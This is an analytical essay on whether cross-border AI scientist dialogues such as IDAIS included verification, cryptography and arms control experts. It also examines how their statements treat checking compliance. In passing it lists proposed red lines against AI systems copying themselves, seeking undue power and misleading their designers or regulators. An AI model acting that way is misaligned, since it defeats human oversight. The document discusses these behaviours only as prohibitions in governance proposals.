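# Verification and arms control expertise in cross-border dialogues between AI scientists

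## What are AI scientist dialogues, and what does it mean to verify an agreement?

AI scientist dialogues are unofficial international meetings at which researchers, usually joined by policy experts and former officials, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what governments and companies should do about them. The best known bring together scientists from China and the West. Since 2023, several have ended in joint statements in which the scientists ask for verification, meaning some way to check that developers or states are doing what they promised. The scientists have written much less about how to do the checking.

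One possible explanation is that the dialogues included too few people who know how to verify an agreement. Arms control officials check whether rivals keep their promises as part of their job, and many of the tools for checking promises about AI would come from hardware security engineers and cryptographers. Judging this explanation requires knowing what an unofficial meeting can decide and what people who use the word "verification" mean by it.

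### What an unofficial meeting can settle

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. In 1981 the US diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track II" for unofficial contact, between members of hostile groups or nations, that might help resolve their conflict. Participants in a Track II dialogue speak for themselves. If serving officials join in a private capacity, the meeting becomes Track 1.5. The distinction is not always clear, because some people who hold no office come with something close to instructions from their governments.

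Neither kind of meeting carries official weight. The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, a set of interviews with its staff, describes such meetings as a private place to say things that official counterparts cannot or will not say. Nobody there can sign a treaty, open a data centre to inspectors or promise government funding. R. David Edelman, an American who takes part in one such dialogue with China, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore policy ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Deniability makes a joint statement easier to sign, but it also removes one of the usual reasons for making the text exact, because no government will have to abide by it.

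Ideas reach governments by other routes, such as private briefings, memos and newspaper articles. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that the American members of that group discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before a meeting in May 2024 and intended to report back afterwards. One participant said that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi without earlier Track II work. The participant was judging their own influence, but the route they described is plausible.

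The same group shows that unofficial (Track II) talks can be specific. A former senior US official who took part recalled that the Chinese side preferred to begin with broad principles. The group then played through scenarios. In one, a weapon kills a pilot from the other country, and the country that fired it blames the algorithm. Participants soon saw that nobody would believe this excuse unless the weapon's owner had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. Over several years, the group moved on to shared definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and draft standards for testing them and investigating accidents.

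Official talks on AI between the United States and China have been rare. The first took place in Geneva in May 2024, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as a mismatch in which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the next round of talks, still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

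A summit in September 2026 added a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said the dialogue is under way. But neither government accepted any slowdown, as SCSP noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), so the summit produced no limit on AI development for either side to verify.

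### Three series of meetings

Three series matter most for the question of verification, and they differ in purpose.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, gather senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. IDAIS lists three later meetings, in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. At each of these three, participants agreed a consensus statement and then took it to officials, company executives or other policymakers. IDAIS is close to pure Track II, though an official of a Singapore government agency signed the Venice statement.

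Singapore's International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which met in April 2025 and again in May 2026, looks more like Track 1.5, because a government agency provides the secretariat and staff of several countries' AI safety institutes contribute as individuals. The first meeting aimed to identify research areas that deserve priority, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The second drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and its results appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda that excludes AI policy research from its scope.

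The third series is a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It had run for seven years by mid-2026. Edelman says mutual interest, not mutual trust, has kept it going. His Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject. The center sees Track II as a supplementary channel during such gaps, where experts can build a consensus that official talks may later draw on.

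### Two meanings of "verification"

Engineers use "verification" to mean establishing whether a system meets its specification (system verification). Arms control officials use it to mean establishing whether another party is keeping an agreement, when that party may have reason to cheat and secrets to protect (treaty verification).

The glossary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, uses the engineering definition of verification. Verification there means providing justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, summarised as "did I build the system right?" Validation is summarised as "did I build the right system?" A note says that these definitions apply only within the document and that other authors use the terms differently. The section on verification covers red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find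 harmful behaviour), mathematical bounds on what a system will do, and research into how models work inside, none of which involves a rival state.

A few pages later, however, the same document uses "verified" in the treaty sense. It discusses chips that can produce trustworthy attestations about "who is running what, where, and how much", on which the parties to an international agreement could rely. It suggests that with such chips, countries could have agreements "verified across borders" without exposing valuable intellectual property. The glossary definition does not fit here, because an agreement is not a system built to a specification. In the introduction, "certain verification mechanisms" appear in a list of things on which competitors might cooperate, and either meaning would fit.

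The difference matters as soon as somebody tries to act on a text. Take a rule that no AI system may copy itself to other computers without human approval. This is a red line, a capability or behaviour that AI systems must never have or show under a proposed agreement. An engineer doing system verification obtains the model and tests whether it can copy itself or tries to, which the developer will often want to know too. If a laboratory in a rival country presents an excellent test result, better testing of that model would not show whether it is the one the laboratory actually uses, whether the laboratory has another model that it has not mentioned, or whether anyone removed the safeguards after the test. Conversely, a state may act in good faith and still own a model with a dangerous fault.

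An agreement on red lines would need both kinds of verification. A machine learning researcher and a diplomat can therefore both be satisfied with a call for "verifiable" red lines, even though the researcher may be thinking of better evaluations and the diplomat of inspections.

Some people involved in IDAIS clearly mean verification in the treaty sense. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Perspectives* (2026), Saad Siddiqui, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, calls verification a key topic of the dialogues. He compares what AI would need with nuclear arms control and with Open Skies, a treaty under which members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Siddiqui is one organiser speaking personally, and signatories may have understood the term differently.

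Such misunderstandings can last a long time. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general in the group that met in Thailand, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had misunderstood each other about lethal autonomous weapons, and grasped the difference only after they had put their definitions in print. The Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system". A misunderstanding about "verification" may be harder to notice, because the word's two meanings divide professions at least as much as countries, so translating it into Chinese would not necessarily reveal the problem.

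### The three kinds of specialist

Hardware security engineers design chips and computers that keep secrets and resist tampering, and they attack existing ones to find weak points. The chip in a bank card, for example, holds a secret key that should never leave it, and an engineer may measure tiny changes in the chip's power use while it calculates to see whether the key leaks out. The corresponding technique in AI verification is remote attestation, in which a chip or computer produces a signed report of the software it is running, which a distant party can check. An engineer would worry about an owner who has physical access to the chip, a well-equipped laboratory and a reason to forge the report.

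Cryptographers devise mathematical methods for keeping information secret or proving that it is genuine. They state their assumptions and prove what follows from them. When a phone installs an update, it checks a digital signature, using a scheme cryptographers designed, to make sure that the update came from the manufacturer and that nobody altered it on the way. Cryptographers also invented the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs are attractive to a country that wants to show compliance without showing its models.

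The third group is people who have negotiated or carried out arms control agreements. They settle what counts as a missile or a test, how many inspections each side may make, and what an inspector may see. Some also carry out the inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the parties needed on-site inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about adequate verification, meaning how much remaining uncertainty about cheating a government decides it can accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

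Much of this third trade is defining terms. Before official US–China talks on AI resumed in 2026, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to do no more than settle basic terms, such as what a frontier AI model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

### One agreement as a running case

As an example of an agreement to verify, suppose that two rival states promise to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Daley analyses a stricter version for the United States and China, which forbids any run above the threshold unless the state both declares it and lets others monitor it. Both versions give each side warning of what the other is about to build, but neither limits how capable a model may be.

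Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the length of the run in seconds. With invented but realistic figures, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent use for 100 days, give about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the threshold is 10^26, nobody has to declare that run. With 30,000 chips, the total passes 10^26 and the run must be declared. A state that admits to only a third of its chips can therefore make a run above the threshold appear to fall below it. It could also split the run among several companies or move part of it abroad.

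This is a treaty verification problem because it is hard to establish that a state has no undeclared training runs, and no test of a declared model can show this. The state under inspection may have a motive to cheat, since surprise is most useful to a state that hopes for a decisive lead. It also has secrets unrelated to cheating. To judge whether a run stayed under the threshold, as Daley points out, monitors might ask for chip inventories, details of how the chips connect, usage records and network traffic. From these they could also learn how fast the state can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work. Monitors also need to detect violations early, because proof that arrives after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

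Daley assumes throughout, without trying to prove it, that both governments want reciprocal warning enough to accept some monitoring. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, and a zero-knowledge proof would not change that. Nor could such a proof determine how much doubt the two governments should accept, or whom they should trust with ambiguous evidence.

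## Who has taken part, and why were they chosen?

IDAIS publishes the names of the people who sign its statements, so readers can partly check whether the dialogues included verification experts. It lists 19 signatories for the first meeting, near Oxford in 2023, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai, a total of 106 signatures from 58 people. Six people signed all four times: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum.

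| Meeting | Machine learning and AI | Security or cryptography | Law, governance and policy | Diplomacy and politics | Business | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Venice, 2024 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 13 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 32 |

The table counts each signatory once per meeting, under the field they are best known for rather than their current job. But anyone with a substantial research record in computer security or cryptography goes in that column, even if they are better known for something else. Research on attacking or protecting AI models counts as machine learning. The three people under "other" are a mathematical physicist, a philosopher and the founder of a charitable foundation.

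This rule is meant to favor the security column, so the table is more likely to overstate than understate how many specialists signed. Some other placements are debatable. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences builds brain-inspired AI and also works on AI ethics, and Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua and chief scientist of the company Zhipu AI. Both are listed under machine learning. Moving a few such people to other columns would not change the overall pattern.

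AI researchers made up about half the signatories at the first two meetings and about two in five at Shanghai. The number of governance signatories grew the most, but part of that growth came from the organisers, since four of the twelve governance signatories at Venice and three of the twelve at Shanghai worked for the Safe AI Forum. Ten signatures came from people in security and cryptography, including four from Andrew Yao.

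The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research programme, hosted a fifth meeting on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only four signatories in its text, all founders of the series, so the table ends with the Shanghai meeting.

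### The cryptographers who were there

Yao is one of the founders of modern cryptography. In 1982 he asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without either revealing how much they own. His solution started the field now called secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result from their secret inputs and learn nothing beyond the result. He won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on the theory of computation, including cryptography.

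The millionaires' problem resembles the position of two states that want to compare their training compute without showing each other their data centres. Yao's method would not stop either state from entering a false number, but few people are better qualified than Yao to explain what such methods can and cannot do.

Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, signed at Oxford and Beijing. She is a computer security researcher who later moved towards machine learning. She and colleagues developed Keystone, an open-source design for enclaves, which are walled-off parts of a processor that keep a program's data hidden even from the machine's operating system. Enclaves also support remote attestation. Her work is probably the closest of any signatory's to what verification on AI chips would need.

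Ed Felten of Princeton, who signed only at Oxford, has spent much of his career breaking the security of computer systems. In 2006, he and his students showed how to plant vote-stealing software on a widely used American voting machine. Two years later, he was part of a team that recovered encryption keys from computer memory after the power had gone off, because memory chips lose their contents more slowly than most people had assumed. That attack requires physical access to the hardware, which a state would have to its own chips. Felten had also served as deputy US chief technology officer, so he knew how a government receives technical advice.

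Kwok-Yan Lam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore signed at Beijing and Venice. His early research was on authentication protocols, which let two machines verify each other's identity. He directs the university's Digital Trust Centre and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Xu Wei of Tsinghua, who signed at Shanghai, researches computer systems and has worked on making multi-party computation practical for commercial use.

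One of the most eminent living cryptographers has been at the centre of the series from the start, so the premise that the dialogues had no specialists is wrong for cryptography. It is closer to the truth for hardware security. Song and Felten both know how hardware protects secrets or fails to, but neither appears on the Venice or Shanghai list. No signatory's listed post at any of the four meetings is with a company that designs or makes chips. Apart from Xu, the participant at Shanghai closest to being an infrastructure engineer was probably Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun, who earlier worked on the networks that connect machines inside data centres. Someone with that background could say a lot about what a large training run looks like from outside the data centre, but less about whether its owner could forge a chip's signature.

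### Diplomats, but no inspectors

Three of the 58 signatories count as diplomats or politicians. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed at Venice. The other two have had more to do with arms control than those categories suggest.

Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain. In April 2003, when she headed the foreign ministry's Asian department, she led the Chinese side in three-way talks with the United States and North Korea about North Korea's nuclear programme. The talks gave her first-hand experience of nuclear diplomacy with Washington, but not of verification, because they ended without an agreement.

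Dan Baer was US ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) from 2013 to 2017. The OSCE's members exchange information about their armed forces and accept some inspections. During those years, it also sent unarmed monitors to eastern Ukraine, who reported ceasefire breaches and whether heavy weapons had left the front line. An ambassador in that post would have seen how governments argue over what monitors report and where they may go. Baer was not a monitor or inspector himself, and his job covered elections and human rights as well as arms control.

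Among the governance experts, Robert Trager, who signed at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, has the strongest claim to verification expertise. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* describes him as a social scientist who specialises in international relations and the regulation of frontier AI (the most advanced models). He co-wrote a long 2025 study of how states could verify international agreements on AI. He knows the literature as well as anyone, but he is a scholar, not a negotiator. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also signed at Venice, is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank with a large nuclear policy programme, but he himself is a lawyer and former judge.

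None of the 58 appears to have made a career of negotiating the verification terms of arms agreements or carrying out inspections under them. This is the expertise most clearly missing from IDAIS, followed by hardware security, though cryptography is represented.

### Signing, attending and drafting

A list of signatories may omit people who attended. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees of the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but does not list him as a signatory. Ya-Qin Zhang co-convened the Venice meeting but is absent from the Venice list. IDAIS's records are inconsistent about whether he and Dawn Song signed there. If both did, the total rises to 33 and the security column to three.

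Some specialists may also have attended and chosen not to sign. Serving officials and employees of chip companies would have good reasons to keep their names off a public statement. The counts above cover only people who signed, so a kind of expert missing from them may still have been present.

Not everyone who signed the Venice statement helped to write it. FAR.AI's account of the meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), places the drafting in the first half of the event. Policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the later part, and the scientists presented the statement to them. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) adds that Robinson and Cuéllar joined the discussions on the second day, and that Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part remotely. Of the three diplomats and politicians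 who signed, then, one took part remotely and another arrived after most of the drafting was over, so their signatures are not good evidence that diplomatic expertise did much to shape the text.

Experts at these meetings were also not necessarily asked to work on their own fields. Yao attended as a convener, and in Shanghai also as a host, because he is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the meeting's organising partners. A convener has to keep the group together and persuade officials to listen, which doesn't require him to write a protocol with a chip designer. At Venice, verification shared the first day's discussions with at least three other topics: early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes and international governance. That left too little time for even a group of cryptographers to make much progress.

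### Who goes to the other dialogues

Singapore's exchange draws on a wider set of technical people. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) include Xiao Yajun of Huawei, which designs AI chips, and Yuejin Du of Zhejiang University, who spent much of his earlier career in network security. Tan Yong Khiam of Nanyang Technological University and the Singapore research agency A*STAR, who also contributed, works on machine-checked proofs that software does what its designers intended. Another contributor, Pan Xudong of Fudan University, had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Working for a chip company does not necessarily make someone an expert in chip security, and Tan specialises in system verification. But these contributors could help to plan research on verification tools, and the Singapore meetings are held to plan research.

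The best-known participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue come from diplomacy and national security. The dialogue's early leaders were John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, who directed the Tsinghua centre where Xiao Qian works. Edelman handled international cyber policy at the White House before he became an academic. The group that met in Thailand included Jack Shanahan, another retired general. People with these backgrounds have spent years thinking about how a rival might misread a military system, but they may have less to contribute on how training runs work.

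Fu Ying therefore took part in both the scientists' series and the security series. She could have told the organisers of IDAIS what the security talks were like and whom to invite from them.

Arms control organisations have also joined unofficial talks on AI when the subject was closer to their usual work. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which came out of US–China Track II talks. Both wanted to keep non-state actors from misusing modern biology. That goal does not require either side to detect cheating by the other, so the participation of arms control organisations does not by itself put treaty verification on the agenda.

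In April 2026, more than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and the AI industry met in California to discuss AI in the nuclear and biological fields. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published the results in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* through a nonproliferation research centre. The conference secretariat adopted the principles on the basis of the discussions, so the organisers did not need wording that every participant would sign.

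These meetings suggest that arms control specialists are available and interested in AI. They seem to attend meetings about AI and weapons, while the scientists who worry about losing control of AI attend different ones.

### What the organisers were looking for

IDAIS has not published rules for choosing participants. The closest thing is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who run or fund such meetings, which Heide, an IDAIS organiser, helped to write. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published it on 31 October 2023. On the same day, CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced the statement from the first IDAIS meeting in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which lists Heide as the press contact. The guide is good evidence of how one organiser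 was thinking at the time, but it does not prove why any particular person was invited.

The paper focuses on dialogues about catastrophes caused by AI systems whose aims differ from those of their developers. Participants would come from American and Chinese institutions, and possibly others. None would officially represent a government, and most would have a technical background in machine learning or AI more broadly. The paper says other kinds of dialogue could be useful too, but it keeps the subject narrow because a group that tries to cover every harm from AI has time to discuss each one only superficially.

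They hoped such a group would become what political scientists call an epistemic community, an international network of experts who come to share an understanding of a problem and carry it back to their own institutions. Such networks seem to have helped nuclear arms control. Guest and colleagues expected much of the meeting's influence to come afterwards, from private conversations between participants and their own organisations. For that purpose, a company's chief scientist or a famous professor whose former students run AI companies is more useful than a retired missile inspector, who would know far fewer influential people in AI.

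The guide also advises participants to try to find out together what is true, and organisers to discourage them from treating the event as a negotiation. The authors argue that technical questions help because they more often have right answers that people can work towards together, and the habit of working together may then continue when the conversation turns to policy. They cite the problem-solving workshop, a practice from the Track II literature in which the parties jointly analyse the causes of a dispute instead of repeating their positions.

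The advice on atmosphere suits AI researchers well but arms control negotiators rather badly. Negotiators are skilled at working out what the other side needs to hide and what it will give up, and at finding wording that holds even if the other side is acting in bad faith. Guest and colleagues never propose excluding negotiators, but an organiser who followed the advice would have little reason to look for them.

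The authors also suggest that organisers spend little time on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks or finding submarines, because people tend to frame national security as zero-sum. They would rather focus on accidents that could hurt everyone. They also worry about participants' reputations, since outsiders might accuse them of consorting with an adversary and officials might accuse them of conducting foreign policy without permission. Although the authors do not make this point, a meeting that included several former treaty negotiators would look more like unauthorised foreign policy than a meeting of computer scientists.

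Their third caution is that discussions of safety can reveal how to build more capable systems. This might make institutions reluctant to send people, speed up the whole field, and increase the number of actors able to build dangerous models. The guide therefore recommends banning the sharing of technical specifics, choosing participants who will follow the rules, and keeping conversations conceptual where possible. It also raises the possibility of limiting attendance to researchers who do not themselves advance the frontier. However, the guide warns against exaggerating the danger, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it.

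Participants may lose little by discussing AI safety only at the level of concepts. Verification is harder to discuss this way because monitors would want to see chip inventories and network records, which are the details that a company's lawyers and a country's security services would least want a participant to discuss at a conference abroad.

IDAIS did not follow the guide exactly. Some signatories work for companies that build advanced models, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Li Hang of ByteDance, and the chief executive and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI. The London meeting discussed cyberattacks, though by non-state actors, a threat the United States and China can face together.

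### Room for specialists in the guide

The same guide describes ways to include people with other skills. Organisers can split participants into working groups, particularly when the main group is deadlocked, and can choose members with relevant expertise if a topic requires it. One example, taken from a Track II handbook, is a working group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience might help them get past a disagreement that the other participants could not. Higher turnover between meetings would also make it easier to bring in new expertise, but would somewhat weaken relationships among the regular participants.

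The authors also suggest that experts compile a glossary explaining the nuances of technical terms in different languages. They note that a shared glossary seems to have helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security. Their suggestion was good advice, given the trouble with the word "verification".

They also proposed monitoring as a topic, suggesting that a dialogue might discuss a system for tracking large clusters of AI chips, perhaps through a registry of individual chips. A regulator would then know to look for unlicensed training if somebody owned a lot of computing power but had never applied for a licence to train a large model. Under this scheme a government would check companies on its own territory, but the information required is much the same as for an agreement between states to declare large training runs. So at least one organiser of IDAIS thought from the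 beginning that a group made up mostly of AI scientists should discuss monitoring, which hardware engineers and inspectors know most about.

Guest and colleagues also recognised that agreement can be superficial. They described a survey of 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, in which 98 per cent supported measures such as independent audits of models. The researchers who ran the survey had warned that its abstract wording might explain some of this consensus. Guest and colleagues proposed that dialogues try to make such measures more concrete while keeping everyone's agreement, but did not say who could do this for monitoring.

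### How solid is the advice?

Little research existed on AI safety dialogues in 2023, so Guest and colleagues based their recommendations partly on past events that had brought people from different countries together to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They describe their search for these events as non-systematic. They also used handbooks by experienced Track II practitioners and their own experience of AI governance, though they acknowledge that they had little experience of safety dialogues in particular.

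The first search produced three cases. The most important was the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Another was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The third was a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019 and did not focus on catastrophic risks.

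The authors acknowledge weaknesses in these precedents. Pugwash happened decades ago and had relatively few Chinese participants. Its organisers liked to think that scientists could set aside their national loyalties. Historians have found that scientists did not always do so, though the ideal preserved some goodwill in bad years. Asilomar had little to do with hostile states, since 86 of its participants came from American institutions and only 12 from institutions in countries not then allied with the United States. The Track II handbooks mainly concern violent conflict, often between groups inside one country. The authors tell organisers to depart from their advice where its reasoning does not apply.

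A further weakness, which they do not discuss, is that at Pugwash and Asilomar, their best examples of meetings of scientists, many of the scientists were specialists in the subject under discussion. The biologists at Asilomar knew how to make an organism that could not survive outside a laboratory, and the nuclear physicists at Pugwash knew how bombs worked. Paul Berg, who led the organisation of Asilomar, thought that such technical questions kept the participants engaged. Machine learning experts have comparable expertise in how to make a model safe, but less in how to tell whether a rival's chips accurately report what they run. Inviting scientists is therefore sound advice, but it leaves open which scientists to invite.

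### The case for AI scientists

Supporters of IDAIS have made a more public argument based on moral authority. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the series to the 1955 appeal by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others for scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. On this account, the people who created a technology have a special standing to warn about it, and politicians in rival countries may believe them even when they would not believe each other. *Noema* is not a neutral judge, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting.

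Still, the argument has some force. When Hinton, Bengio and Yao sign the same statement, officials in either country will find it harder to dismiss the danger as the other side's propaganda or as a worry of people who do not understand the technology. Guest and colleagues add that each country may hold back on safety because it expects the other to do nothing, and that a joint statement can at least show that experts on both sides are worried. An arms inspector's signature would be much less persuasive, because few people outside the profession could name an inspector.

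There are signs that officials listen. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the statement they received in Beijing in 2024. Ya-Qin Zhang has claimed that many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues' statements as a credible reference when writing policies and regulations. Zhang is a founder of the series and did not identify any such policy, so his claim should be discounted somewhat. But it fits how the organisers chose their guests. They wanted people whom presidents and chief executives would agree to meet, and those guests' signatures were a large part of what the organisers had to offer.

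## How specific are the dialogues' statements about verification?

Inspectors at a data centre need to know what they may look at and what would count as a violation, and negotiators have to settle this beforehand. For an agreement on AI, they would need answers to at least eight questions:

1. What does the agreement limit? It could be training runs, numbers of chips, what a finished model is able to do, or what it actually does.
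2. At what threshold? In the running case, this is 10^26 operations.
3. Who declares? It could be the company that trains the model, the owner of the data centre or the government.
4. What evidence do monitors collect? They might want chip inventories, electricity records or signed reports from the chips themselves.
5. Who gets access, and to which sites?
6. Which secrets stay protected? These might include military work, customers' data and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.
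7. How likely must monitors be to detect cheating, and how fast?
8. Who settles disputes when the evidence is ambiguous?

The speed of detection is easy to overlook. In the running example, 30,000 chips perform about 10^24 operations a day, so the run passes the threshold on the 97th of its 100 days. Monitors who could act only after that point would have less than four days before the model was finished. Negotiators who want warning therefore have to decide how early monitors should detect a hidden run and how often they can tolerate missing one.

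Even treaties often leave such details to annexes, and scientists can't reasonably be expected to write one at a three-day meeting. The questions are still useful for comparing their statements. A rule that lets a government check companies at home may not help it check a rival country.

### Rules for companies at home

IDAIS (2023), the statement from the Oxford meeting, never uses the word "verification", but it asks for several things that monitors would need. Developers would have to register models above "a certain capability threshold", including open-source copies. Governments would monitor large data centres, and independent auditors would examine developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would also give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave, which a regulator could later compare with what the systems did.

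The signatories presented these measures as domestic regulation. The main joint task they gave governments was to preserve the ability to shut down an AI system and all its copies if it crossed a red line. They recommended defining such lines but did not define any. Bengio and Russell's comments in CHAI's press release were about system verification, which would require developers to show that their systems were safe before building or deploying them.

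The Beijing signatories supplied the red lines five months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, unduly increase their own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. They also should not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four red lines.

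An inspector would have trouble applying some of this wording, because it is unclear how much power is undue or how large a financial loss must be to count as serious. The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, which testers can look for before release, but the one on power seeking forbids actions, so somebody would have to watch the model wherever it runs. A rival state might conceivably get permission to test one copy of a model, but it is much less likely to get permission to watch every copy.

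The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", but gave no figure for compute. The only numerical target in either statement is that developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and someone would still have to decide which research counts as safety research.

The most interesting proposal from Beijing is an international audit of countries' regulations. Auditors would judge whether each country's rules met global standards, and its access to global markets would depend on the result. This is the first proposal in the series for checking on states. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, similarly audits how well countries supervise their airlines. Such an audit is useful if the main worry is weak supervision, but it probably would not find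 a laboratory that the government was hiding.

### Venice and the word "verify"

According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the Venice meeting focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines. The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which is more than twice as long as the Oxford statement and the first in the series to use the word "verify". It is more concrete about verification than a call for research would be.

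Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. Early-warning thresholds would mark the capability levels at which a model might be close to a red line. Auditors would get "sufficient access to developers' staff, systems and records" to check developers' claims. The word "sufficient" is open to dispute, but access to staff is valuable because an employee might mention a project that no test of a declared model would reveal.

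The passage on verification research is about 220 words long. The signatories proposed international funds for safety research and privacy-preserving verification methods, which would grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. States would use the verification methods to check developers' test results and safeguards, and might later use them to check one another's "declarations of significant training runs", which is very close to the running case. The evidence would come from independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms on AI chips. The signatories wanted international teams to develop the methods and try to break them, which is sensible because few governments would trust a method that only a rival had tested.

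The Venice signatories used "verify" in both senses, once in the same sentence. They wanted states to be able to verify safety claims "made by developers, and potentially other states". Checking a developer's claim that its model refuses to help with weapons, for example, would be system verification, while checking a state's claim that it has no undeclared training runs would be treaty verification. Elsewhere, they suggested system verification while a model is running, through automatic checks that the assumptions in its safety case still hold.

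The signatories' wording suggests that audits of developers seemed closer to them than verification between states. They wrote that states "should" require the audits, but that the methods "may" one day allow states to verify other states' claims, and that comprehensive verification "could" happen "eventually". They did not say how large a significant training run is or how reliably monitors should detect a hidden one. They proposed an international body to set standards and, over time, to help enforce national safety rules, but they did not propose a procedure for one state to accuse another.

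### From verifiable red lines to a legal compact

By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the proposal's name included the word "verifiable". According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to run rigorous safety evaluations, including red-teaming, and to monitor models before and after release. A summary on the Chinese news portal NetEase adds that outside assessors would take part before release.

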